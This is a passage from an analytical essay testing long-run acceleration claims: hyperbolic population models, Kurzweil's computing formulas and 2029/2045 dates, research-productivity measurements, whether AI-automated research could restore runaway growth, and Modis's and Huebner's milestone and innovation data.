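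The hyperbola fits much better between 1700 and 1970. Growth was already picking up in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, before factories, so the change to industry was not a clean break either. In Hanson's fit, too, this transition was smoother than the one from foraging to farming. Some of the early growth was recovery from the Black Death, and some came from American crops such as maize and potatoes.

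The 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have used its formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. The last column, based on Kremer's series, implies larger errors. A hyperbola fitted to growth over the first millennium misses 2027 by more than 750 years, and one fitted to growth from 1000 to 1500 misses it by about 300. A scholar in AD 1 who fitted a hyperbola to the previous thousand years would have predicted an infinite population around AD 420.

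Roodman's model can account for some of this because it allows for long interruptions. The decline of the Roman and Han Chinese empires and the plagues of late antiquity could all be random setbacks on a rising path. But a model that allows for so much randomness is hard to refute with the few doubtful figures available for the farming era. Garfinkel's objections weaken the claim that the speed-up in growth followed a law that can be used to date the next one. They don't cast doubt on the speed-up itself, since growth in the twentieth century was more than ten times faster than in any period before 1500, and no plausible correction to the ancient estimates would remove that difference.

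### Why population left the hyperbola

Population growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve. Parents keep having large families for a few decades, so the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too. The process began in parts of Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and spread to most of the rest of the world in the twentieth.

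IBTimes UK reports that world population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the doomsday paper. It attributes the fall in fertility to easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, the growth of cities and changing choices about family life. The UN projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100.

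Cohen's explanation for the 1960 model's failure, that people chose smaller families, fits the evidence better than one based on resource limits, because births fell in country after country while people were becoming richer and better fed. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests instead that the model failed because it left out the limits on resources that make a classic logistic curve level off. We can't infer how many people the Earth could support from the shape of the UN's projected path, even if it looks like the upper half of a logistic curve.

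In terms of Kremer's model, technology kept improving after the transition, but the gains raised incomes instead of population. Kremer allowed for this in an extended version, in which population growth first rises with income, then falls once people are well off. The end of hyperbolic growth is therefore compatible with his account of the past, although it removes the forecast of a singularity.

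The demographic transition also explains part of the apparent hyperbolic growth just before the break, because death rates fell before birth rates did and the gap was temporary. Much of the record population growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from falling death rates, especially among children. That gain can happen only once, because after nearly all children survive, further medical progress adds little to growth. Yet these years were the closest to the fitted singularity, and the latest data points have the most influence on its date.

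Population growth fell below the hyperbolic curve a few decades before the curve's calculated singularity, and Korotayev expects the pace of milestones to depart from its curve in the same way. The comparison is a reasonable warning against extrapolation, but population growth slowed for reasons specific to births, and nothing equivalent has to happen to technology.

### Could AI close the loop again?

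Several economists and AI researchers have asked whether machines could replace the link that the demographic transition broke. Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and output. Growth would no longer depend on how many children people had. Davidson defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years.

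Later work has relied more on modelling automation directly and less on extending the historical curve. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI published GATE, a model that links spending on computing to the share of tasks AI can perform, and that share to investment and output. Its simulations can produce growth far above anything on record. This result depends on assumptions about how much computing it takes to automate each further task and how readily the economy can expand in the tasks that machines have taken over, rather than on estimates of ancient populations.

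The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a much more cautious result in a recent working paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They used the record of automation in the American economy to set the values in a model where machines gradually take over producing both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates slowly in their model. Output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

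In Jones and Tonetti's model, "weak links" slow growth. When tasks depend on one another, the slowest limits the total. If software writes a drug company's reports in seconds but trials on patients still take years, new drugs arrive only slightly sooner. Output is still limited by the tasks people do, even after machines have taken over most of the others.

These forecasts differ mainly on whether AI will take over nearly every task or leave some essential ones to people. Kremer's mechanism can't settle this, because in his model, people both came up with ideas and did all the other work that turned those ideas into food and more people. An AI system that could only come up with ideas would replace just the first of these contributions.

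The long record is more useful against the opposite assumption, that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is a natural limit. For most of the farming era, anyone who projected past growth forward would have ruled out the modern economy. Annual growth in world output rose about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and a further rise to 30 per cent would be tenfold. Explosive growth is therefore hard to dismiss as unprecedented, but two earlier accelerations, both driven by people, are too few to show how likely a third is.

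## Does progress feed on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating?

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, progress brings better tools, more money and new methods, which then produce further progress. All three have helped computing. But this feedback can lead to acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Kurzweil's model leaves out this growing difficulty.

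### Better tools, more money and new methods

In his talk for Edge, Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. This shows that computers help design better computers, but not that the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. If new software doubles the speed of design work but the next chip needs four times as much work, that chip takes twice as long to design.

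Success also attracts money, but the link between spending and progress can be interpreted in more than one way. Under Wright's law, a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially, just as they do under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws on historical data and found that they predicted costs almost equally well. A smooth fall in the price of computing could therefore come from ever larger sales, in which case it would slow if sales stopped growing exponentially.

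Kurzweil's argument about new methods relies on a sequence of five computing technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and he argues that research on a successor intensifies as people see a method nearing its limits. But successive S-curves produce exponential growth only if the gains and timing are right. For example, growth is exponential if every new method multiplies performance by ten and lasts ten years. If each adds a fixed amount instead, growth is linear, and if each takes longer to arrive than the last, growth slows even though there is always a successor.

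Sometimes no new technology takes over from the old one. Jets replaced propeller planes on long airline routes around 1960. Concorde, a supersonic airliner, might have been the next step, but it was too expensive and made its last flight in 2003. Airliners still cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of picking technologies that fit his law and leaving out those that break it. One of the trends the review lists from his book has since failed. Processor clock speeds rose exponentially for decades, but Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and only a little over 6 gigahertz twenty years later.

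Kurzweil has an answer for clock speed. He argued in 2001 that the best measure is computing speed per unit of cost, which includes every kind of improvement. Chipmakers kept raising that measure by running many calculations in parallel. He also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but they still make processors from silicon transistors, and the density of those transistors is still rising, though more slowly than before. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post by a research institute that studies AI risk, accepts that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. That is a good reason to take such trends seriously, but it doesn't show that technology must follow them.

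### Does the feedback work in biology?

Kurzweil applies the same explanation to evolution, but only part of it fits. Evolution reuses earlier inventions. Animals as different as flies and mice lay out their bodies with related sets of genes, so neither lineage had to evolve that system from scratch. DNA and sexual reproduction also changed how evolution works.

The argument about resources applies to technology but not to biological evolution. A company that sells more computers can spend the profits on designing better ones. A successful species gets more food and leaves more offspring, but it cannot invest them in its next adaptation, and evolution's success does not increase the sunlight that feeds nearly all life.

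Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce in their present surroundings, so it also can't seek a successor when a body plan reaches its limits. Kurzweil said in the Edge talk that once body plans were mature, evolution "could then concentrate on higher cortical function", but large mammals got their opportunity from an asteroid impact. Of Kurzweil's causes, only the reuse of earlier inventions operates in both biology and technology, so evidence about computers can't explain the biological half of his curve.

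### The 2001 model of computing

In Kurzweil's 2001 model, the feedback between computing power per dollar and knowledge of how to build computers produces only ordinary exponential growth, so it can't explain acceleration on its own.

Kurzweil calls his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But under a less conservative assumption, such as V rising in proportion to W², the exponent in the growth equation would be 2 and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, which he rules out.

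The acceleration in the model comes from spending on computers, which grows exponentially at a rate c. With k as a constant, the equation dW/dt = ke^(ct)W has the solution

ln(W/W₀) = (k/c)(e^(ct) − 1).

The essay mistakenly prints this instead:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t).

The essay's solution contains t² because raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas in the correct solution, a double exponential, the growth rate rises by the same percentage. If both give growth of 10 per cent in year 10 and 20 per cent in year 20, the essay's solution gives 50 per cent in year 50 and the double exponential gives 160 per cent.

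The slip doesn't affect his forecasts, because he made them with a separate formula fitted to data on 49 calculators and computers:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about ten and a half months in 2026.

The formula does cause a different problem for the model. In the formula, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold per century. In the model, that rate rises in step with spending on computers, so spending would also have had to rise only 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2 per cent a year. Actual spending grew much faster. The revenue of IBM, which sold tabulating machines before computers, grew by roughly 8 per cent a year after inflation between 1914 and 2000. If spending grew by 8 per cent a year, the growth rate in the model would rise almost 3,000-fold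 in a century. The extra spending must have produced far less acceleration than Kurzweil's equations imply.

### Did computing accelerate in the twentieth century?

Kurzweil's claim about the data is better supported than his model. He reported that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the acceleration with different data. They used six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, measured both as raw performance and relative to cost or volume. Five of the series start in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the values that set a new record for performance, and allowed for the tendency of neighbouring values to fall on the same side of the trend.

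They then fitted

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, α and β set the position and pace of the curve, and λ sets its shape. This is the general solution of the growth equation in another notation, with λ equal to 1 minus the exponent p. Growth is exponential when λ is zero and heads for a singularity when λ is negative. The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so simple exponential growth did not fit any of them.

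That result supports Kurzweil, but it leaves open what kind of acceleration took place. Nagy and colleagues also tried his double exponential and a line made of two ordinary exponentials, with a single change of pace where they join. In five of the six series, the two-part line scored better than the curve with a singularity on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The double exponential scored worse than the singularity curve in four. The differences were too small to show which curve fits best, and the dates of the possible singularities were too uncertain to be useful.

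The two-part line matters because it doesn't require continuing feedback. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measurements of computer speed, found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. One such jump between two steady rates would make simple exponential growth fail the test, but it would give no reason to expect another. The data also come from a compilation published in 2006, so they can't show whether computing kept accelerating after that.

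### What $1,000 buys now

Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026. Its figures from 2000 onwards are for the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, so a fair comparison has to state the type of calculation. Graphics processors are the obvious hardware to compare with his figures, because they do these simple calculations cheaply and are available for around $1,000.

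The table uses two of Nvidia's top consumer graphics cards, the RTX 4090, launched in October 2022 at $1,599, and the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999. Numbers stored with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process, and many neural networks work well with 8 or even 4 bits.

| | October 2022 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 9 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 4-bit operations | 8 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 |
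| 8-bit operations | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 32-bit operations | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 |

*Operations per second per $1,000, calculated from Nvidia's peak figures and launch prices. The 4-bit operations use whole numbers on the older card and floating-point numbers on the newer one.*

The newer card is faster, but its price rose about as much as its speed. It falls short of the formula's value for its launch date by a factor of 60 with 4-bit numbers and nearly 1,000 with 32-bit numbers. The shortfalls grow to about 130 and 2,100 when measured against the formula's value for 2026.

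Adjusting the figures does not come close to closing the gap. Correcting for inflation since 2000 would raise the actual values by a factor of less than two. Other adjustments would lower them, because programs rarely reach a card's peak speed, the prices leave out the rest of the computer, and manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while Kurzweil may have meant one calculation to include both.

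Two cards are too few to establish a trend. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Using fewer bits brought large additional gains, but little room remains for more because numbers are already down to 4 bits. Price-performance has continued to grow exponentially, but its doubling time is more than twice as long as the one Kurzweil reported for 2001, so the acceleration he extrapolated did not continue.

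### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He bases these dates, his two best known, on computing trends rather than on the milestone chart.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Under the fitted formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in late 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains, 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, in 2049. Kurzweil knew that hardware would not be enough and allowed more time for software, which he expected to come largely from studying the brain.

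Kurzweil explained in his 2005 book why he dated the Singularity to 2045. He assumed that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, which he took as the capacity of all human brains together. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. He thought a change of that size would be profound enough to count as the Singularity.

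Popular accounts sometimes misstate Kurzweil's figures. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, reports that Kurzweil expected human-level AI once technology could perform a trillion operations a second, and that he predicted this for 2029. A supercomputer had already reached that speed by 1997, and in his 2001 essay Kurzweil estimated that one brain runs at 20,000 times that speed.

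Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității. Ray Kurzweil spune că oamenii se vor contopi cu inteligența*, a Romanian news article, reports that Kurzweil's 2024 sequel repeats the 2045 date for the singularity that he gave in 2005. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report from September 2026, says he still expects human-level AI around 2029. He also expects that by 2045, tiny robots in the brain's capillaries will connect people to computers and make people up to a million times more intelligent. If intelligence rose only as fast as the price of computing fell, a millionfold rise by 2045 would take 20 doublings, or about one a year from 2026. At one doubling every two and a half years, the increase would be about 200-fold.

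The shortfall in hardware affects the two dates very differently. Buying enough of the 2025 cards to match Kurzweil's estimate for one brain in 4-bit operations would cost about $24,000 at the launch price. That is a lot for a household, but a company could easily afford it, so the price of hardware is no obstacle to human-level AI in 2029. However, his estimate for the brain could be far off. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

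The slower trend is much more damaging to the 2045 date. If we start from the 2025 card's 4-bit speed and assume a doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 operations per second until about 2117. Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several powers of ten in his brain estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. That was true of his formula, which by the 2020s gains a power of ten every three years, but with the slower doubling time each power of ten takes more than eight years.

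### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a critique, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in MIT's *Technology Review*. They granted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They objected that the law of accelerating returns only extends past rates of progress into the future, and that such laws "work until they don't".

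Allen and Greaves's main argument concerned software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs it as the claim that human-level AI requires either a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains without that understanding, or an equivalent system built from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. They thought brain science faced a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more they find still to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which they point out that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons, which makes its structure harder to understand.

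Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects the brake with a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. The number of ways to divide parts into groups rises extremely fast with the number of parts, from 52 for five parts to 115,975 for ten. Koch estimated that examining every possible interaction among the two million neurons in his visual cortex example would take about ten million years, even if the methods improved as fast as computer chips.

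Koch's figure is a worst case, because nobody needs to examine every grouping if a system divides into separate modules. Two independent modules of five parts each have only 104 groupings in total. How hard the brain is to understand therefore depends on how modular it is, which can't be determined from its number of neurons.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes much of his reply. He compared his law with thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that individual inventions are similarly unpredictable but the overall trend is regular. The analogy explains how chaotic events could produce a smooth trend. But physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of an enormous number of molecules, while the computing trend rests on five successive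 methods and nobody has derived it.

He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested. The genome contains the brain's design, which he estimated at only tens of millions of bytes. That design produces about 100 trillion connections by repeating similar patterns many times, and an AI system could also learn what experience adds. The genome's size limits how long a description of the newborn brain must be, provided one already knows how cells turn genes into tissue. But a short description can be hard to find, so we can't tell from this argument how long the research will take.

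Kurzweil's most successful reply was that engineers don't need a complete theory of the brain. He noted that much of AI had progressed with little insight into how the brain performs similar tasks. Developers have since built capable AI systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without the scientific understanding of human cognition that Allen and Greaves thought had to come first. The complexity brake may well slow brain science, but it did not hold back AI in the way they expected.

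A more general version of the objection doesn't depend on the brain. The NESS (2010), a blog by members of a sceptics' society, argued that some problems get exponentially harder as people seek further gains, which can cancel out the benefit of exponentially better tools. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in speech recognition takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If computing power doubles every year, each improvement takes 3.3 years, and accuracy rises at a steady pace. Soon afterwards, neural networks made speech recognition much more accurate, so in that case a new method did take over, as Kurzweil would have predicted. The arithmetic is still correct, and economists have since measured how fast problems get harder in several industries.

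### How much more research does each doubling take?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined it as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

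Computer chips were their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. The research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

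These figures already include the help that researchers got from better tools. Chip designers used ever faster computers throughout the period, just as Kurzweil describes, and they still needed 18 times as much effort to keep the same pace. Nagy and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of a chip plant doubles every three years.

Bloom and colleagues were right to measure output in percentages for testing Kurzweil's forecast, because the forecast requires the percentage growth rate itself to rise. Kurzweil could object that research productivity soared if output is measured in transistors added. Transistor numbers rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years, so each unit of research effort added far more transistors at the end than at the beginning.

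Their findings fit a simple equation:

growth rate of A = aS/A^β.

A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder. When β is zero, each researcher always produces the same percentage growth. When β is positive, every doubling of A multiplies the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β.

If growth is steady, S and A^β must rise at the same rate, so

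growth rate of A = (growth rate of S)/β.

For chips, research effort grew by about 6.7 per cent a year and the technology by 35 per cent, which makes β about 0.19. Each doubling of the technology took 14 per cent more research than the one before. This exponential growth in effort was enough to keep Moore's law exponential, but not to make it accelerate.

Kurzweil's model has the same form with β equal to zero. Adding even a small positive β to it changes the result completely. His equation becomes

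dW/dt = ke^(ct)W^(1−β),

and in the long run W grows in proportion to e^(ct/β), an ordinary exponential. This would also explain why decades of fast-growing spending on computers did not produce the enormous acceleration that his original equations imply.

Exponential growth of this kind lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. At 6.7 per cent a year, effort would have to rise another 800-fold in a century, and hiring more people can't achieve that if world population peaks in the 2080s. If the effort behind chips stopped growing, progress would continue more slowly. With the same β, the growth rate would fall from 35 to about 17 per cent a year after 15 years, and the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four.

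### What if machines did the research?

Automated research would change this calculation by restoring the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. Better technology could again lead to more researchers, because a company can copy an AI system onto as many computers as it can afford.

Suppose AI systems did all chip research, and their effective number rose in proportion to the computing power a fixed budget could buy. If that power tracks A, S is proportional to A and

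growth rate of A = a′A^(1−β),

where a′ is another constant. The growth rate now rises with A whenever β is below 1. With chips' value of 0.19, every doubling of A would raise research effort by 100 per cent and the effort needed by only 14 per cent. In the growth equation, the exponent would be 1.81, high enough for a mathematical singularity.

The same equation shows why nobody should take that result literally. Starting from growth of 35 per cent a year, A would become infinite in about 3.6 years, roughly the time it takes to build and equip a chip factory. Faster design can't help if each new design has to wait for a plant, and experiments and deliveries also take time. Better AI software doesn't have to wait for new factories, but researchers have to test it on existing computers, so a shortage of computing power could still hold them back.

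β also differs between fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so each doubling of productivity would make further research more than eight times as demanding. Research effort that rose only in proportion to productivity would double, so growth would slow even if research were fully automated. The case for runaway feedback is therefore much stronger in computing than in the economy at large, unless progress in computing supplied the economy with AI researchers faster than its other research problems got harder.

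Partial automation falls between these cases. Imagine that effective research effort is people^(1−s) × machines^s, where s is the share of the contribution that comes from machines and the number of machines rises in proportion to A. While s is below β, growth settles at

(1 − s)n/(β − s),

where n is the growth rate of the human research workforce. For chips, raising s from zero to 0.1 would almost double the growth rate, from 35 to about 65 per cent a year. Growth would be faster but still exponential. If s rose above β, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people.

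For chips, that threshold is only 19 per cent, but the formula assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of people. If some steps need human judgement or slow physical tests, they become the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. If an AI system does 90 per cent of a research project instantly but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the project goes at most ten times as fast. Improving the system further would not speed up the project until the system could do some of the remaining work.

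## Has the pace kept rising since the curve was drawn?

Kurzweil's milestone charts stop in the 1990s, so the three decades since can test them. The result for milestones depends on whether AI counts as one and, if so, from what date. Measured indicators also conflict. Important innovations became rarer relative to population during the twentieth century, but AI has improved faster since about 2024 than before.

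### Did the milestones arrive on time?

In 2020, Modis wrote that the exponential trend in his original list implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. In a longer paper, first published in a journal in 2022, he counted five missing milestones and found nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy in the previous 25 years. His logistic curve put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. He suggested that the first could be a cluster of advances in fields such as AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a crewed mission to Mars. The second, he suggested, could be teleportation or the creation of life.

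In 2025, Modis decided that AI was a milestone comparable to the internet. He dated it to 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast.

| Curve | First milestone after the internet (1995) | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009 | 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012 | 2020, 2024, 2026 |
| Modis's logistic curve, before he counted AI | 2033 | 2078, 2146 |
| Modis's bell curve, after he counted AI | 2023 (AI itself) | 2050–2052, 2085–2092 |

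*Modis's dates come from his papers of 2022 and 2025. The hyperbola's dates follow from Korotayev's formula, 2.054/(2029 − t).*

Korotayev's hyperbola implies that the next milestone should have come (2029 − 1995)/2.054, or about 17, years after the internet. Modis dates that milestone, AI, to 28 years after the internet, which is 1.7 times as long. None of the 26 earlier gaps in the canonical list differs from the curve by a factor of more than about 1.5, so the hyperbola's first forecast was less accurate than its fit to any of those gaps.

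Modis's logistic curve, which implied a wait of 38 years, did better than his exponential, which implied 14. He had also named AI as a candidate in advance, which makes the match more impressive. The exponential's failure is little evidence against Kurzweil, however, because Kurzweil's own exponential has a fixed doubling time in years and implies none of these dates.

Counting AI also moved the next milestone in Modis's forecast from 2078 to about 2050. He now suggests that this milestone could be bioengineering and nanotechnology, which he had earlier grouped with AI for 2033. If the date of one event can move the next forecast by 28 years, the curve can't give reliable dates.

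The supposed peak of complexity has also moved. Modis's original analysis put it at the internet, while the 2025 fit puts it about three quarters of the way from the internet to AI. He wrote in 2002 that "we are sitting on top of the world", in 2022 saw no reason to revise this, and in 2025 thought that the arrival of AI reinforced it. Because his peak has stayed in the present as the years have passed, it is open to the same suspicion as Kelly's "traveling mirage".

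Modis wrote in 2026 that the intervals between milestones have recently been shrinking more slowly. The main evidence for this in his table is two 46-year gaps followed by a 28-year gap before AI. But the 2025 paper also gives dates that average all the events in each cluster, and with those dates the last four gaps are 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. With either set of dates, the gap before AI is the shortest in the record. Milestones on Modis's own list were therefore still arriving faster up to 2023, and the decline he forecasts has not yet begun.

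### Could any result count against these forecasts?

Modis's exponential forecast has no rule for deciding which events count as milestones, so anyone who names them after the fact has a lot of freedom to make it succeed or fail. A supporter could match 2009 with the smartphone, 2015 with CRISPR gene editing, 2018 with the first gene-edited babies, 2020 with mRNA vaccines, and 2021 with AlphaFold's public database of protein structures. An opponent could dismiss all five as refinements of the internet, DNA and computing.

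The date of a milestone is just as flexible. Modis says he uses the date when society began to feel a milestone's impact, so he dates AI to 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. If Modis had dated AI to that year, the gap after the 1995 milestone would have been 17 years, as Korotayev's hyperbola implies.

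The sources for the newer list don't settle the matter. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and the paper credits two of them and two other scientists with suggesting one or two milestones each. He also reused three lists from his 2002 study and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. The three older lists predate the 2023 AI milestone, so it must have come from ChatGPT, the four scientists or Modis himself. A chatbot trained mostly on modern writing is also likely to share that writing's recency bias.

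Modis has considered this bias. In 2012 he wrote that someone had told him to add Facebook, saying it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He suggested that forgetting could by itself explain the exponential pattern. His later lists nevertheless include social media, in the same entry as AI.

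He now argues that the most important events are likely to be remembered, and that people recognised most of the recent milestones immediately. The first point is plausible for farming or printing. The second is doubtful, because the *New York Times* reported the transistor in 1948 in a few short paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news.

A forecaster could make the test fair by choosing the judges, the definition of a milestone and the deadline in advance. If the judges then found another milestone as important as AI by, say, 2035, that would count against Modis's bell curve. Korotayev expects his hyperbolic formula to fail by 2029, so the forecast to test is the slowdown he thinks will follow. A list of milestones could confirm that slowdown only after several long gaps.

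### Turning points that have already passed

Two of the calculated singularity dates have passed. Korotayev reports that in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko calculated a date of 1981. Panov's date was 2004. The rate of change did not become infinite in either year, and neither man expected it to. Grinchenko treated the years after 1981 as a period of slower evolution, and Panov later studied a slowdown in scientific and technological growth.

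Korotayev interprets his own dates of 2027 and 2029 in the same way. He argues that the slowdown began decades earlier and puts the turning point for world population and economic output at 1973. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also expects the trend to bend, as population growth did in the 1960s. As one example, he groups discoveries in fundamental physics since the late sixteenth century into topics and finds that these topics developed fastest in the first half of the twentieth century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics.

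These formulas are more believable as predictions of a turning point than of an infinite rate of change, but reading them that way also makes them harder to disprove. Continued acceleration could mean that the turning point is still ahead, and a slowdown would count as confirmation. The four dates span almost half a century, so either outcome could fit. The claim of a slowdown needs support from something other than the lists used to calculate the dates.

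### Huebner's innovations per head

The best-known evidence for a slowdown comes from *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California. Huebner used a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, which he put in the mid-fifteenth century, and divided the number in each year by world population.

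The resulting rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell. Huebner's fitted curve peaks in 1873. He inferred that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further advances would be possible but not worth their cost. By his estimate, the world had reached 85 per cent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. He also considered whether the cause was that people were nearing the limits of the human brain, and mentioned AI as an invention that might raise the rate again.

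Dividing by population greatly affects Huebner's result. Kurzweil's curve tracks the number of major changes per year, whereas Huebner measured innovations per person. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but world population grew by a larger factor. The table multiplies his fitted curve by population to get the total number of innovations per year.

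| Year | Events per billion people | World population, billions | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 1980 | 9 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 6.1 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3 | 7.9 | 23 |

*Calculated from Huebner's formula; the last row is a forecast, using the population expected at the time.*

The yearly total on Huebner's curve keeps rising for about a century after the rate per person has peaked, then levels off around 1980, close to Grinchenko's turning point. The fall after that is much less certain, because Huebner chose a bell curve, which has to come down eventually. His data end in 2003, so checking the forecast for 2024 would require extending his list by the same standard.

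Huebner's list also has the usual selection problems. He argued that it probably understates the decline because it counts 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. But even with that much detail for recent decades, it may leave out changes whose importance was not yet clear in 2004.

Huebner's second measure, the number of patents granted to US residents divided by the US population, didn't depend on anyone's choice of events. It peaked in 1916, but it rose noticeably in the 1990s, which already cast some doubt on his bell curve. Bailey (2005) noted in *Creative Accounting* that by 1999 the rate had recovered to 75 per cent of its peak. In 2019 US residents received about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, more than at any time on Huebner's graph. Patent counts are a poor measure of important inventions, because changes in law and company strategy affect them,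 but they no longer support a long decline.

Other futurists disputed Huebner's conclusion at the time. In Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, the futurist John Smart replied that innovation was becoming harder for people to see, not slowing down. If machines make more of the improvements inside other machines, a historian may record fewer of them. Smart could be right, but his claim is hard to test because it explains missing innovations by saying that nobody can see them. According to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last but expected a long, slow decline that would mirror the earlier climb.

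Huebner's finding is most convincing as evidence that each innovation took more effort. More people, with more education and better tools, produced fewer listed innovations per person. This fits the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, but the total output of innovations could still be rising, level or falling.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

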